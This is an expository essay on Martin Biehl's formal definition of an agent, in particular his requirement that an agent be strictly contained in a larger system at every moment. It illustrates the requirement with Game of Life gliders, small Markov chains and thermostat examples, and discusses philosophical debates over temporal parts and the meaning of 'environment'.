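# Why an Agent Must Be Part of a Larger System

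## Agents, environments and Biehl's working definition

An agent is something that acts. People are the standard example, but many researchers also count bacteria, and some would add robots, companies or nation states. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies life-like processes in simulations and other artificial media, have tried to define the word precisely enough to work out from a complete description of a system whether it contains agents, and where.

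Martin Biehl's doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018), proposed a definition under which an agent must be part of a larger system. Everything that exists, taken as a whole, therefore cannot be an agent. Biehl thought that anyone who speaks of an agent and its environment has already accepted this condition, so he did not consider it new.

### Laws and agents

Biehl's problem is how agents fit into a world governed by physical laws. Suppose these laws determine everything that happens, either outright or by fixing its probability. An agent, in the usual sense of the word, makes some things happen rather than only having things happen to it. But if the laws already determine every event, there seems to be nothing left for the agent to determine. So either the laws do not determine everything or there are no agents.

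That dilemma is weaker than it looks because it treats the agent and the laws as rival explanations of the same event. In ordinary cases they are compatible. A falling tree, for example, can crush a car without suspending gravity. Biehl soon turns to an underlying question, which is what makes some regions of space, followed through time, agents. If the laws determine everything and are the same everywhere, then they are the same in a volume of space with a person in it as in one without. Yet the two volumes differ, and Biehl remarks that the one with the person is usually much more dangerous. He wants an answer that also works for simple organisms, so it can't depend on anything specifically human.

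### From the consensus description to Definition 64

Biehl took the ordinary meaning of "agency" from *Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. They reviewed definitions from robotics, computer science and biology and found that most used words such as "perception", "action" and "goal" without explaining them. So they started from a description they expected nobody to dispute, which was that agency involves at least "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" and doing it "within a specific environment".

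They drew three conditions out of this. There has to be a system distinct from its surroundings (they call this individuality), the system has to be the active source of what it does (interactional asymmetry), and its activity has to be able to succeed or fail by some norm of its own (normativity). Their test cases show how the conditions come apart:

- Gas in a container lacks individuality, because only the container marks it off from anything else.
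- A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and is the source of the tremor, but the tremor answers to no norm.
- When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's temperature stays where the kitten needs it, yet the mother does the work.
- A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

The definition that Barandiaran and his co-authors settled on is much more demanding. It requires an autonomous organisation that regulates its own coupling with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. Biehl adopted only the thin description. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran went further than that earlier definition, arguing that autonomous systems far from equilibrium ground a form of causation peculiar to agents, in which actions replace events and norms replace laws. Biehl instead keeps the laws and asks what agency could be under them.

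His own version is Definition 64 of the thesis. An agent is "a distinguished entity contained within a strictly larger system", and it exhibits "perception, action, and goal-directedness". (The full sentence leaves it slightly unclear whether the entity or the system does the exhibiting. Biehl's comments settle that he means the entity.)

Most of this definition restates the consensus description. Biehl treats "action" as interchangeable with "doing something by itself", and "goal-directedness" with "according to certain goals or norms". He added perception because many other definitions require it, and because the three authors' references to interaction suggested to him that they would accept it. "Distinguished" means only that perception, action and goal-directedness set agents apart from all the other entities in the system. A soap bubble, for example, may well be an entity, meaning a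 thing with its own identity, without being an agent.

Biehl's most important substitution replaces "a specific environment" with "a strictly larger system". He did this mainly to emphasize that something exists which contains the whole agent and something more. The something more can be an environment in the usual sense, but the definition does not require that. "Strictly" rules out an agent that is everything there is, even briefly.

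### What Biehl leaves open

Biehl's definition is unfinished, as he acknowledges. He gives formal accounts of entities, actions and perceptions but not of goals, and he calls the result proto-agents. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) presents the same accounts of action and perception in shorter form and also leaves goal-directedness to future work.

He also calls Definition 64 "very weak". It allows an agent to have any goal, no matter whose interests the goal serves. Writers on living organisms often require more, for example that the goals include the agent's own survival. The weakness makes the condition about the larger system apply more widely, because anything that meets a stricter definition made by adding requirements to Definition 64 must also be part of a larger system. But this does not justify the condition, which Biehl wrote into the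 definition, so the reasons for it have to come from somewhere else.

Biehl imagines testing a definition like this on a beaker of chemicals, given a full formal model of its dynamics. A good definition of an agent would let us reliably predict which starting conditions and outside influences lead to a bacterium. An easier test would be to predict which computer simulations contain agents and see whether other researchers found the results convincing. Nobody had carried out either test on his definition, and he did not expect anyone to do so soon.

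### A simple universe with exact rules

For several reasons, Biehl studied the question in a class of very simple universes with exact rules rather than in real physics.

The main reason to use a toy universe is that the apparent conflict is between agents and laws of any kind, so simple laws produce it as well as complicated ones. Biehl and Polani argue that the rules of such a universe determine, perhaps with some randomness, what happens everywhere at all times, so nothing inside it can make anything happen beyond what the rules bring about anyway. This is the original puzzle without the physics. An exact setting also guards against self-deception. Once the universe is fixed, every other notion has to be built from its ingredients, which makes it possible to detect an account of agents that only seems compatible with the laws. Biehl also did not want to assume physical notions such as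 energy at the start. If it turned out that agents cannot exist without something like energy, he would count that as a discovery.

Studying agents in a lawful world also requires a world that can plausibly contain them. Biehl reasons that the safest choice is a model of the entire universe, which by definition contains every living organism. The next safest is a model of the Earth with its atmosphere and radiation, followed by models of ponds, tidal pools and other ecosystems. The toy universes stand in for these systems.

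This choice could be a bad one, because the project fails if no useful notion of an agent fits into universes this simple. Biehl says it is undecided whether one does. If not, he thinks we might at least learn why these universes are too simple.

The best-known member of the class is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. It is a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At each time step, a cell's new state depends only on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours. A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three neighbours are live. These rules apply to every cell and are the entire physics of the system.

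Some arrangements of cells hold together under these rules, and the glider is the favourite example. It has five live cells. In the diagram, "#" stands for a live cell and "." for a dead one, and each block shows the same patch of the grid:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
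# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

After four steps, the glider's original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right. People watching would say that the glider has moved, although the cells stay in place and only switch on and off. A few steps later, the glider occupies none of the cells it began with, and people still call it the same glider.

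Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, has used the glider for years as a model of a minimal individual, and Biehl builds on his work. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), Beer sorted the outside disturbances that can reach a glider by whether they destroy it, then mapped how the glider reacts to each one it survives. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024), Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul counted the surroundings in which a glider survives to the next step. A glider can take sixteen configurations: two basic forms, each in two mirror images and four orientations. A patch of 78 cells, enough for a glider and two layers of surroundings, can be filled in about 144 thousand trillion ways with a glider at the centre. The glider survives to the next step in only about 183 trillion of these, roughly one in 800.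 The figure overstates the danger on a nearly empty grid, because most of those fillings are crowded with live cells. Still, whether a glider survives to the next step depends on cells that are not part of it.

Small enough grids can be described completely. Beer (2019), in *Bittorio revisited*, worked out the full dynamics of a glider and of its environment, derived the possible "lives" a glider can have, and located them in the map of all transitions between states of the whole universe.

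None of this makes the glider an agent, and Biehl does not even commit to calling it life-like. He uses it because it is a definite thing inside a definite whole, and because it clearly illustrates most of his formal terms.

### The vocabulary

A *variable* is anything that can take one of several values, such as a cell that can be live or dead. A *time step* is one tick of the universe's clock, such as the change from the first block of the diagram to the second. Biehl treats a cell at step 0 and the same cell at step 1 as two separate variables, so a grid of 16 cells followed over five steps, as in the diagram, has 80 variables.

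A *multivariate Markov chain* is a system of several variables whose joint state at each step depends only on the joint state one step before, possibly with some randomness. The Game of Life is one, because computing the next grid requires only the present grid. It would still be one if every cell had a one-in-a-thousand chance of not following the rule, but not if cells died after ten live steps in a row, unless each cell's state also included its age. Biehl works only with finite chains. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because any computer simulation is finite, including those that approximate continuous chemistry or moving particles.

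A *trajectory* is one complete history of the system, with a value for every variable at every time. One of the smallest chains in Biehl's thesis has two variables, each 0 or 1, over three time steps. That gives six entries with two options each, or 64 trajectories. Neither variable ever changes, so only four of these trajectories can occur, one for each way of setting the two variables at the start.

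A *spatiotemporal pattern* fixes the values of some variables at chosen times and leaves the rest open. "The left variable is 1 at the first step and the right variable is 0 at the third" is a pattern in the two-variable chain. "The left variable is 1 or the right variable is 0" is not, because Biehl's patterns are lists of values and cannot include an "or". A trajectory is a pattern that leaves nothing open. The glider's path across the grid is also a pattern, with different cells fixed at different steps. Following Beer's analysis, Biehl counts a border of dead cells as part of the glider, in addition to the five live ones.

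A *time-slice* is the part of a pattern, or of the whole system, that belongs to one time step. Each block of the diagram shows one time-slice of the glider and part of the time-slice of the grid around it. Biehl writes V for the set of all variables in the chain and A for the set of variables that a given pattern fixes. Vₜ and Aₜ are the parts of V and A that belong to step t.

Even the two-variable chain has 729 patterns, counting the empty pattern that fixes nothing, since each of the six entries can be 0, 1 or open. In a Game of Life grid, nearly all patterns are arbitrary combinations, such as three unrelated cells at three unrelated moments. A theory of agents therefore needs a criterion for which patterns count as things, and Biehl calls the chosen collection an *entity set*. He tentatively proposes including a pattern if every part of it makes every other part more probable. Agents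 are the members of the entity set that also perceive, act and pursue goals.

Biehl calls the larger system the most fundamental term in Definition 64, because one cannot say what the parts are before saying what they are parts of. The definition therefore specifies the chain first, then the entities within it, and finally which of those entities are agents.

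## What "strictly larger" requires at each moment

Biehl explains that his definition requires the system to be larger than the agent for as long as the agent is present. Being larger "only in the temporal domain" is not enough. So when he writes that an agent "cannot be *everything that exists* for any amount of time", he excludes any agent that is everything for even a moment, not only one that is everything from beginning to end.

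### The condition in symbols

Biehl labels each variable with a pair (j, t), where j names a cell or other component and t names a time step. V and A, the variables of the whole chain and those of the agent, are then sets of such pairs. One set is a *proper subset* of another, written ⊊, if everything in it is also in the other and the other has at least one further member. Biehl gives his condition in prose, but it translates directly into his notation:

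> For every t at which A_t is not empty, A_t ⊊ V_t.

At each step when the agent exists, then, it occupies some of that step's variables and leaves at least one out. The variables it leaves out form the set V_t \ A_t, "V_t without A_t". Biehl and Polani define the environment of a pattern at time t as the values of exactly these variables, so in their sense of the word a strictly contained agent always has an environment. (Whether the variables left out have any effect on the agent is a separate matter.)

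A larger system must contain the entire agent and something else. In Biehl's setting, every pattern consists of variables from the chain, so the chain contains every pattern entirely. The condition can therefore fail only if there is nothing besides the agent.

The condition also depends only on which variables the agent occupies, not on their values or the system's laws. One can therefore check strict containment without running the system, whereas Biehl's proposed test for whether a pattern is an entity requires the probabilities of the pattern and all its parts.

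Some of the entities Biehl found in his small chains exist at the first and third time steps but not at the second. Strict containment applies to such an entity only at the steps when it exists. The empty pattern, which occupies nothing at any step, satisfies the formula trivially, so we must also require the agent to exist at some time.

Biehl excludes a weaker condition that is easy to confuse with this one. The weaker condition requires only that A ⊊ V, meaning that the agent leaves out some variable at some time. An entity can satisfy it just by starting late or ending early, even if it includes every variable at the times in between.

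### Three cells and four steps

A universe with three cells and four time steps is large enough to show the difference. It has 12 variable-time pairs. The diagram shows four patterns in it, with "A" for the pairs that a pattern occupies and "." for the rest:

```
          steady      burst       grower      mover
step      1 2 3 4     1 2 3 4     1 2 3 4     1 2 3 4
cell 1    A A A A     . A A .     . A A A     A . . A
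cell 2    . . . .     . A A .     . . A A     . A . .
cell 3    . . . .     . A A .     . . . A     . . A .
```

The steady pattern passes because it occupies only cell 1, which leaves cells 2 and 3 outside it at every step. The burst exists only at steps 2 and 3, when it fills all three cells. It covers 6 of the 12 cell-step pairs, so it meets the weaker condition, but it fails strict containment at both steps.

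How much of the universe's history a pattern covers does not decide whether it passes. A pattern that held cells 1 and 2 at all four steps would cover 8 pairs and pass, while one that filled all three cells at a single step would cover only 3 pairs and fail.

The weaker condition rules out very little. There are 4,095 ways to choose at least one of the 12 pairs, and 4,094 of them meet it. The only one that doesn't is the choice of all 12. Strict containment leaves 2,400. (At each step, 7 of the 8 possible selections of cells leave something out, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 combinations, and one of these is the empty pattern.)

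The grower is a more awkward case. It occupies one cell at step 2, two at step 3 and all three at step 4, so it fails only at its last step. It is tempting to describe it as an agent that stopped being one. But an entity in Biehl's framework is a complete pattern, with its end included, and the condition applies to all of it. The same pattern without its last step is a different pattern, and that one passes. Whether both of them count as entities depends on the test for entities. (Whether a single moment without a remainder ought to disqualify an agent depends on what perception, action and goals need.)

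Biehl's thesis contains an entity much like the grower, although he doesn't discuss it in this connection. It occurs in a chain with two variables and three time steps. At each step, the pair of values has a 97 per cent chance of staying the same and a 1 per cent chance of changing to each of the three other combinations. The entity occupies the bottom variable at the first step, the top one at the second, and both at the third, when nothing is outside it. It passes Biehl's test for an entity, and he shows that it both acts and perceives from the first step to the second, when one variable is still outside it.

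This entity can't be an agent under Definition 64, whatever goals it might have. Biehl never calls it one, so there is no contradiction. But it shows that his test for entities doesn't guarantee strict containment, so the definition of an agent has to add that requirement. The most permissive test he mentions doesn't guarantee it either, because it counts every pattern as an entity, including complete trajectories of the system.

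The result can also depend on how finely a model divides time. Suppose a pattern is absent at step 1 and fills all three cells at step 2, where it fails the condition. If a modeller merges the two steps into one longer step with six variables, the pattern occupies only three of the six and passes, although the universe is the same. Since Biehl wrote "for any amount of time", the sensible choice is to apply the condition at the model's finest division of time.

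### An outside that moves with the agent

Strict containment requires some cell to be outside the agent at every step, but it need not be the same cell each time. The mover in the diagram occupies cells 1, 2 and 3 in turn, then returns to cell 1. By step 3 it has occupied every cell, so no cell stays outside it for its whole life. It still meets the requirement because two cells are outside it at each step.

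The glider from the Game of Life can do the same thing. If we count every dead cell that touches one of its five live cells, as Biehl does following Beer, a glider takes up 22 cells. Put it on a grid of 25 cells whose opposite edges join, so that whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left. In the diagram, "#" is a live cell of the glider, "o" is a dead cell that belongs to it, and "." is a cell outside it:

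```
step 0         step 4
. o o o .      o o o o o
. o # o o      . . o o o
o o o # o      o . o # o
o # # # o      o o o o #
o o o o o      o o # # #
```

Three of the 25 cells are outside the glider at every step, but which three changes as the glider moves. By step 8, every cell has been part of the glider. The glider still meets the "strictly larger" requirement, as it would on a grid with a million cells.

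We could also require a fixed place that the agent never enters, which would cut the 2,400 patterns in the three-cell universe to 720. Biehl's reasoning about entities gives us grounds not to. He holds that a definition of entities must not rule out anything that some agents actually do, and he notes that living cells keep their identity while exchanging the molecules they are made of. It would be odd if an organism stopped being an agent because, over a long life, it had eventually used every molecule in its pond.

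Whether the stronger demand is met also depends on how we label the cells. Biehl points out that renaming the cells at each step can remove an entity's movement from the description. For example, we could always call the cell the mover occupies "cell 1", and then cells 2 and 3 would be permanently outside it. Such renaming is legitimate, though it complicates the update rules and researchers rarely do it. It doesn't affect whether strict containment holds, because we check that within each step, without comparing cells across steps.

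### Inclusion rather than size

The condition "strictly larger" concerns inclusion rather than size. In a finite system, a proper subset always has fewer members than the whole set, but inclusion and size can differ in several ways.

In an infinite universe, a proper part can have as many elements as the whole. For example, a Game of Life grid might extend forever in all directions and contain a pattern that occupies every cell to the left of some line. The pattern's cells can be paired one for one with the cells of the entire grid, so by the usual way of counting infinite sets there are equally many of each. The pattern is still a proper part of the grid because it leaves out everything to the right of the line. Biehl considers only finite chains, so he doesn't need to address this, but anyone who applies his condition to a possibly infinite universe does.

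Size can also be measured by the number of possible states. Two cells that can each be live or dead have four joint states, and a third such cell makes eight. If the third cell can only be dead, the number stays at four. The whole system then has no more states than an agent occupying the first two cells, even though the third cell lies outside the agent.

The larger system does not have to be more complex than the agent either. Biehl observes that human nervous systems are among the most complex things known, and most of what surrounds them is much simpler. The whole can even be simpler than the part. A short sentence can describe a grid coloured like a chessboard, but an irregular patch of that grid takes longer to describe because the description must also specify the patch's edges.

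A larger system in Biehl's sense must include the agent as a part, so size alone is not enough. A climber and a mountain together form a larger system than the climber. The mountain alone does not, even though it is much bigger than the climber, because the climber is not part of it.

"Contained" can misleadingly suggest that the agent is shut in. Gas in a sealed jar is part of the system made up of the jar and the gas, and it would still be part of that system if someone took off the lid. The rest of the system doesn't have to surround the agent either. An agent could be a pattern that occupies the outer cells of a grid and surrounds the rest of the world in the middle.

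In some systems the variables describe particles rather than places. Biehl discusses a simulation by Schmickl and colleagues in which particles gather into cell-like clusters. Each particle has three variables, two for its position and one for its heading, and a cluster occupies the variables of its particles. With 100 particles, the system has 300 variables at each step, and a cluster of 10 particles occupies 30 of them. If a stray particle drifted through the middle of the cluster without joining it, its variables would belong to the remainder, even though the particle was physically inside the cluster.

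### Whether things have temporal parts

Everything above treats an agent as extended over time much as it is over space. Biehl acknowledges that this is one side of a philosophical dispute, which he doesn't try to settle. Since his condition is about time-slices, it might seem to make sense only if that side is right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* (2004) explains the dispute with a comparison. Your head and your feet are parts of you in different places. Perdurantists, whom many writers also call four-dimensionalists, hold that you-yesterday and you-today are likewise parts of you, at different times. Endurantists hold that the whole of you was there yesterday and the whole of you is here today. (Some authors use "four-dimensionalism" for a theory about time itself, which is a different subject.)

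Four-dimensionalists and endurantists disagree about what "part" means, so it is hard to state a condition about parts that both can accept. Sider (1997), in *Four Dimensionalism*, solved this problem by always saying at what time one thing is part of another. The end of a fingernail is part of a person today but not tomorrow if they clip it off in between. Both sides understand the phrase "part of at t". Four-dimensionalists analyse it in terms of temporal parts. On their view, the fingernail's end is part of the person today because its temporal part today is part of the person's temporal part today. Endurantists reject this analysis but still use the phrase.

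With this vocabulary we can restate strict containment without taking a side:

> At every moment the agent exists, the agent is part of the system, and the system is not part of the agent.

An endurantist can accept this as it stands. A four-dimensionalist will read it as a claim about the temporal parts of the agent and of the system. The two will agree about the steady pattern, the burst, the grower and the mover, because they agree about which cells belong to what at any step.

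The restatement also implies that the system has a remainder, a part that lies wholly outside the agent. Sider assumes that if two things exist at t and the first is not part of the second, then the first has a part at t that doesn't overlap the second. So if the system is not part of the agent, it has such a part.

Shortening the last clause to "and the agent and the system are different things" would be a mistake. Some philosophers think that a statue and the lump of clay it is made of are two things, since the lump may have existed first. Sider notes that, if so, each is part of the other while they coincide. At step 4 the grower and its universe are related in the same way. They are different things, because the universe existed first, but neither has a part that the other lacks.

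The two views do differ over the weaker condition. A four-dimensionalist can consider all of time at once and say that the burst is a proper part of the universe, without specifying a time. Endurantists, as Sider describes them, are likely to deny that this makes sense for things that persist. They would have to say instead that the universe existed before and after the burst, and nobody would take that to mean that the burst was inside something larger while it lasted. So it is the four-dimensional picture that makes it tempting to settle for "larger in time only". Biehl's notation fits that picture, because A and V are both sets that extend over all of time. "A is a proper subset of V" looks like the obvious formal version of his definition, which is why he needed the extra comment.

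The difference matters most for stage theory, a version of the four-dimensional picture on which an ordinary name such as "Anna" refers to a different momentary temporal part at each moment. Sider prefers this theory, although he sets it aside in that paper. If agents are momentary stages, the weaker condition excludes almost nothing. The entire universe at noon is a proper part of the universe's history, so it would count as lying within a larger system just because one o'clock also exists. Strict containment excludes it because nothing exists outside it at noon.

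## From an environment to a larger system, and back

Biehl argues only briefly that his condition is nothing new: the larger system can simply be the agent together with its environment. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. An agent has an environment.
2. The environment is not the agent.
3. The agent and its environment exist at the same time.
4. Things that exist at the same time form one system.
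5. So the agent belongs to a system that is strictly larger than it.

Biehl needs the conclusion to hold at every moment of the agent's existence, so the premises have to hold at every moment too.

### Whether an agent always has an environment

Premise 1 is mostly a claim about how people use the word "agent". *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) examines what separates an agent from an ordinary program, and collects ten definitions that researchers and companies were using in the 1990s, mostly for software. Several mention an environment. Others mention something else outside the agent, such as a user it works for or a partner in a dialogue. A couple mention nothing outside it. Researchers at Apple, for example, defined an agent as a persistent software entity dedicated to a specific purpose.

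So premise 1 does not follow from every definition, but Franklin and Graesser give a reason for it that goes beyond usage. In their view, a system is an agent only with respect to some environment, and it can stop being one if the environment changes. Their example is a robot with only visual sensors, which stops being an agent in a place without light. If they are right, being an agent is a relation, like being a tenant, and nothing can be an agent on its own.

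Premise 3 is harder to establish for every moment. In the consensus description that Biehl started from, an agent does something within an environment, so the environment must exist while the agent is doing it. Franklin and Graesser require an agent to affect what it will sense later, so its environment must exist when it acts and again when it senses. Neither wording covers the time in between. A computer could read its input and then calculate for an hour while everything outside it vanishes, with the outside world returning in time to receive the answer. Both wordings allow this, but the computer fails Biehl's condition for that hour.

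No real environment behaves like this. Anyone who thinks of an environment as surroundings will assume it is always there, as it is for a sleeping cat. But the definitions do not include that assumption, so Biehl's condition goes slightly beyond the concept he says it restates.

### Two meanings of "environment"

Premise 2 sounds trivial, but writers use "environment" in two ways, and only one of them makes the rest of the argument necessary.

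Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system "situated within and a part of an environment". The agent senses this environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda. Here the environment includes the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that have to reason about a world they are part of, uses "environment" in the same way. It says that the environment of a character called Emmy "contains her".

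If the environment includes the agent, the environment is already the larger system, so there is no need to combine the agent with its environment to get one. This further assumes only that "part" has its everyday meaning, on which nothing is a part of itself. Philosophers often use the word more loosely and count everything as a part of itself. Under that looser meaning, Franklin and Graesser's wording would allow an agent that is its own entire environment and that senses and acts on only itself.

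The other meaning of "environment" excludes the agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which Franklin and Graesser quote, defines an agent as anything that one can view as "perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. This definition doesn't make the agent part of what it perceives. Franklin and Graesser object that if the environment is whatever provides the input and receives the output, then every program is an agent. On that reading, the environment is what the agent exchanges inputs and outputs with, and premise 4 has to establish that something includes both the agent and the environment.

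David Poole and Alan Mackworth call an agent together with its environment a "world" in the section *Agents Situated in Environments* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. They give the example of an expert system, a program that gives advice, which may depend on a person to supply its observations and carry out its recommendations. They allow the program and the person to count together as one agent. One could also treat the program alone as the agent and the person as part of its environment, and the world would be the same.

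The difference between the two meanings is easy to miss. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) quotes Russell and Norvig's definition alongside Franklin and Graesser's and presents the latter as more comprehensive. It does not mention that the agent is part of the environment in Franklin and Graesser's definition and apparently outside it in Russell and Norvig's.

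Biehl excludes the agent from its environment, since he forms the larger system by adding the agent to the environment. What counts as environment therefore depends on the agent in question. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that looks after a computer's files. It consists of four smaller agents. One wanders through the file system, one compresses files, one backs them up, and one puts Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. The compressor is part of Sumpy, but it belongs to the environment of the agent that makes backups. Premise 2 therefore concerns one agent at a time, and that agent's environment may include parts of a bigger agent but not parts of the agent itself.

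### Whether the two form one system

Some philosophers would reject premise 4. In *Material Beings* (1990), Peter van Inwagen argued that several things compose a further thing only when their activity constitutes a life. On his view, the particles in a bacterium compose a bacterium. Other things exist besides the bacterium, but it and the water around it do not compose a larger object. This is awkward for Biehl because van Inwagen accepts the existence of living organisms, Biehl's main examples of agents, but not of the larger thing that is supposed to contain them.

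The reply is that a system need not be a further object. Biehl needs only a joint description, which assigns a state to the agent and a state to everything else, and says how these states change. A thermostat and a room are enough to show how this works. (Franklin and Graesser accept, with some discomfort, that a thermostat meets their definition of an agent.) Suppose the thermostat is either on or off and the room is either cold or warm. The thermostat is on at the next step if the room is cold now, and the room is warm at the next step if the thermostat is on now. There are four joint states, and the system goes through all of them:

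```
step          1     2     3     4     5     6
thermostat    off   on    on    off   off   on
room          cold  cold  warm  warm  cold  cold
```

This is a multivariate Markov chain with two variables and no randomness. Constructing it took the states of two things and a rule for each, and at no point did it matter whether the thermostat and the room compose a third thing. (Van Inwagen would deny that there are thermostats, strictly speaking, but one could do the same with a bacterium and its pond.)

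One can also state Biehl's condition without mentioning a system, by requiring that at every moment when the agent exists, something exists that is not part of it. Van Inwagen can accept that requirement, so his objection applies only to the word "system".

Biehl considers counting every pattern as an entity, which he likens to "unrestricted mereological composition", the view that any things, however unrelated, together make up a further thing. He finds this unattractive because it would make an entity out of half a glider and half of some unrelated structure far across the grid. He might then seem to face a related difficulty in explaining why an agent can be combined with everything around it.

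The larger system need not be an entity. His chain of two independent variables that never change is an example, if each variable is equally likely to start as 0 or 1. The pattern "the left variable is 1 at all three steps" passes his test for entities, because each part of it makes the rest certain. The longer pattern that adds "and the right variable is 0 at all three steps" fails, because the left variable makes no difference to the probability of the right one. So the left-hand pattern is an entity within a larger system whose complete history is not an entity.

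Premise 4 also does not imply that the combined system is closed. If heat leaks from the room into the street, the thermostat and the room still form a larger system than the thermostat alone, but their next joint state also depends on the weather. Biehl allows for this by including *driven* chains, which are influenced by an outside process such as a heat bath. He says his account of agents works the same way whether or not the chain is driven. A local environment, such as a pond or a room, is therefore enough for the argument.

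### What is left when the agent is taken away

We can also try to argue in the other direction, from a larger system to an environment. If the agent is only part of the system, it seems obvious that the system contains something besides the agent. In mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, this is the principle of weak supplementation: whenever one thing is a proper part of another, the whole has a further part that does not overlap that part.

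Not every philosopher accepts the principle. In Kit Fine's theory of "qua objects", Anna is a proper part of Anna-as-a-judge, which has no other proper part. If such objects exist, something can contain Anna without containing anything besides her. They are not counterexamples to Biehl's condition, because he says that the larger system must contain the agent and "something more". In his formal setting, the principle follows from the definition of a proper subset, so it doesn't have to be assumed separately.

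So if an agent is strictly contained in a larger system, part of that system lies outside the agent. This remainder is an environment in Biehl's sense, because Definition 75 of his thesis includes all of it in the environment, whether or not any of it matters to the agent.

Two additions to the thermostat example show how much an environment can include. Suppose the room is either insulated or uninsulated, which never changes, and its walls are either green or white, which the owner can change at any step. The thermostat's environment at some step might then be "warm, uninsulated, green". If the owner repaints the walls, the thermostat has a different environment by Definition 75, even though the colour never affects whether the thermostat is on or off.

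The insulation also belongs to the environment, but it does affect the thermostat. Suppose that an insulated room stays warm once it has become warm:

```
step          1     2     3     4     5     6
thermostat    off   on    on    off   off   off
room          cold  cold  warm  warm  warm  warm
```

At step 6 the thermostat is off, whereas in the uninsulated room it was on. The insulation caused this difference, although it did not change during either history. So a variable can affect the agent without ever changing, and a variable that changes all the time, like the colour of the walls, may have no effect on it.

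Some features are fixed more firmly than the insulation. Suppose a Game of Life grid has a border of cells that are dead in every possible history. A glider that runs into the border will not carry on as before, but comparing histories can't show the border's effect, because the border is the same in all of them. A modeller could also delete the border cells and write their effect into the rules for the cells next to them. The interior would behave exactly as before, but a pattern that fills it would be strictly contained only in the first model.

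Biehl's phrase "everything that exists" raises the question of whether the border cells exist, but in a toy universe only the modeller can answer it. One could refuse to count variables that have only one possible value. That rule would exclude the border cells but not the painted walls, which have two possible colours and affect nothing.

### Environments made of what matters to the agent

Many people would say that a region that never affects an agent, and is never affected by it, is not its environment. In 1956, the systems theorists Arthur Hall and Robert Fagen defined a system's environment as the objects whose changes affect the system, together with the objects that the system's behaviour changes. On their definition, the insulation belongs to the thermostat's environment but the colour of the walls does not. In Biehl's two-variable chain, neither variable affects the other, so the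 left-hand pattern has no environment, although it has a remainder at every step.

Definitions of this kind need a time limit. Consider a glider on a grid of a million cells. By Definition 75 its environment is every cell except its own 22. In the Game of Life, influence travels at most one cell per step. The 78-cell patch that Beer and his colleagues used therefore includes every cell that can affect whether the glider is still there one step later. Leaving out the glider's own cells, that is 56. The number grows with each further step, and on a finite grid it eventually includes everything. (In his earlier work on the glider's reactions, as Biehl describes it, Beer considered only the states of the boundary around the glider.)

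The insulation raises the same problem in a smaller system. When the room is warm and the thermostat is off, the thermostat will be off one step later with or without insulation, but two steps later it will be on in one case and off in the other. Biehl, who sorts environments by their influence on an agent, notes that in general looking further ahead can separate environments that looked equivalent over a shorter time, but never merges environments that were already separate.

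Some real regions may remain outside a person's environment however long a time limit we set. According to standard cosmology, light that leaves sufficiently distant galaxies today will never reach the Earth, because the expansion of space is accelerating. Nothing that happens in those galaxies from now on can affect anyone here. The galaxies are part of what remains when one takes a person away from the universe, but it would be odd to call today's events there part of that person's environment.

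Writers sometimes move between the two ideas without comment. Miehling and colleagues say that the environment of a system of AI agents is everything external to it, including infrastructure and other humans. They compare this to the term's use in reinforcement learning, where they say it covers everything that can influence the agents' actions or be influenced by them. The two descriptions agree only if everything external can influence those actions or be influenced by them. The difference hardly matters for the engineering problems that interest them, since nobody designing such a system would list things that can't affect it.

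The biologist Jakob von Uexküll's notion of an *Umwelt* is even narrower. An animal's Umwelt consists of what it can perceive and act on, and Biehl traces the modelling of agents and environments as a loop of perception and action to von Uexküll. His best-known example is the tick, which waits on a branch until it smells the butyric acid that mammals give off, then drops, and finds its way by warmth and touch. Most of the forest is outside the tick's Umwelt. Radiation that injured the tick without its noticing would belong to its environment on Hall and Fagen's definition, but not to its Umwelt.

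The Umwelt also raises a problem for premise 2. If it consists of smells and warm skin, it is outside the tick and the argument works. But people also use the word for the world as it appears to the animal, and an appearance might depend entirely on what happens inside the animal. A dreaming person has a world in that sense. Someone who started from this kind of environment could not conclude that anything exists outside the agent. The argument requires an environment made of things other than the agent, however they appear to it.

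### How Biehl's wording is more general

Biehl says that his definition is, "if anything", more general than the consensus description he took from Barandiaran and colleagues. Whether he is right depends on what counts as an environment. If an environment is everything other than the agent, as in Definition 75, then requiring an environment is equivalent to requiring a larger system, provided that both requirements apply at every moment. If an environment must also affect the agent or be affected by it, Biehl's definition requires less. The fuller definition that Barandiaran and colleagues settled on makes this stronger demand, because it has the agent regulate its coupling with its environment, and an agent can't be coupled to something that neither affects it nor is affected by it.

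The difference admits fewer additional agents than one might expect, because Definition 64 also requires perception, which Biehl understands as the effects of the environment on the agent. A pattern that nothing outside ever affects is therefore not an agent, even if it is strictly contained. The pattern that fills the interior of the bordered grid is not an agent however the modeller treats the border. If the border consists of cells, the pattern has a remainder but perceives nothing, and if the border is part of the rules, the pattern has no remainder.

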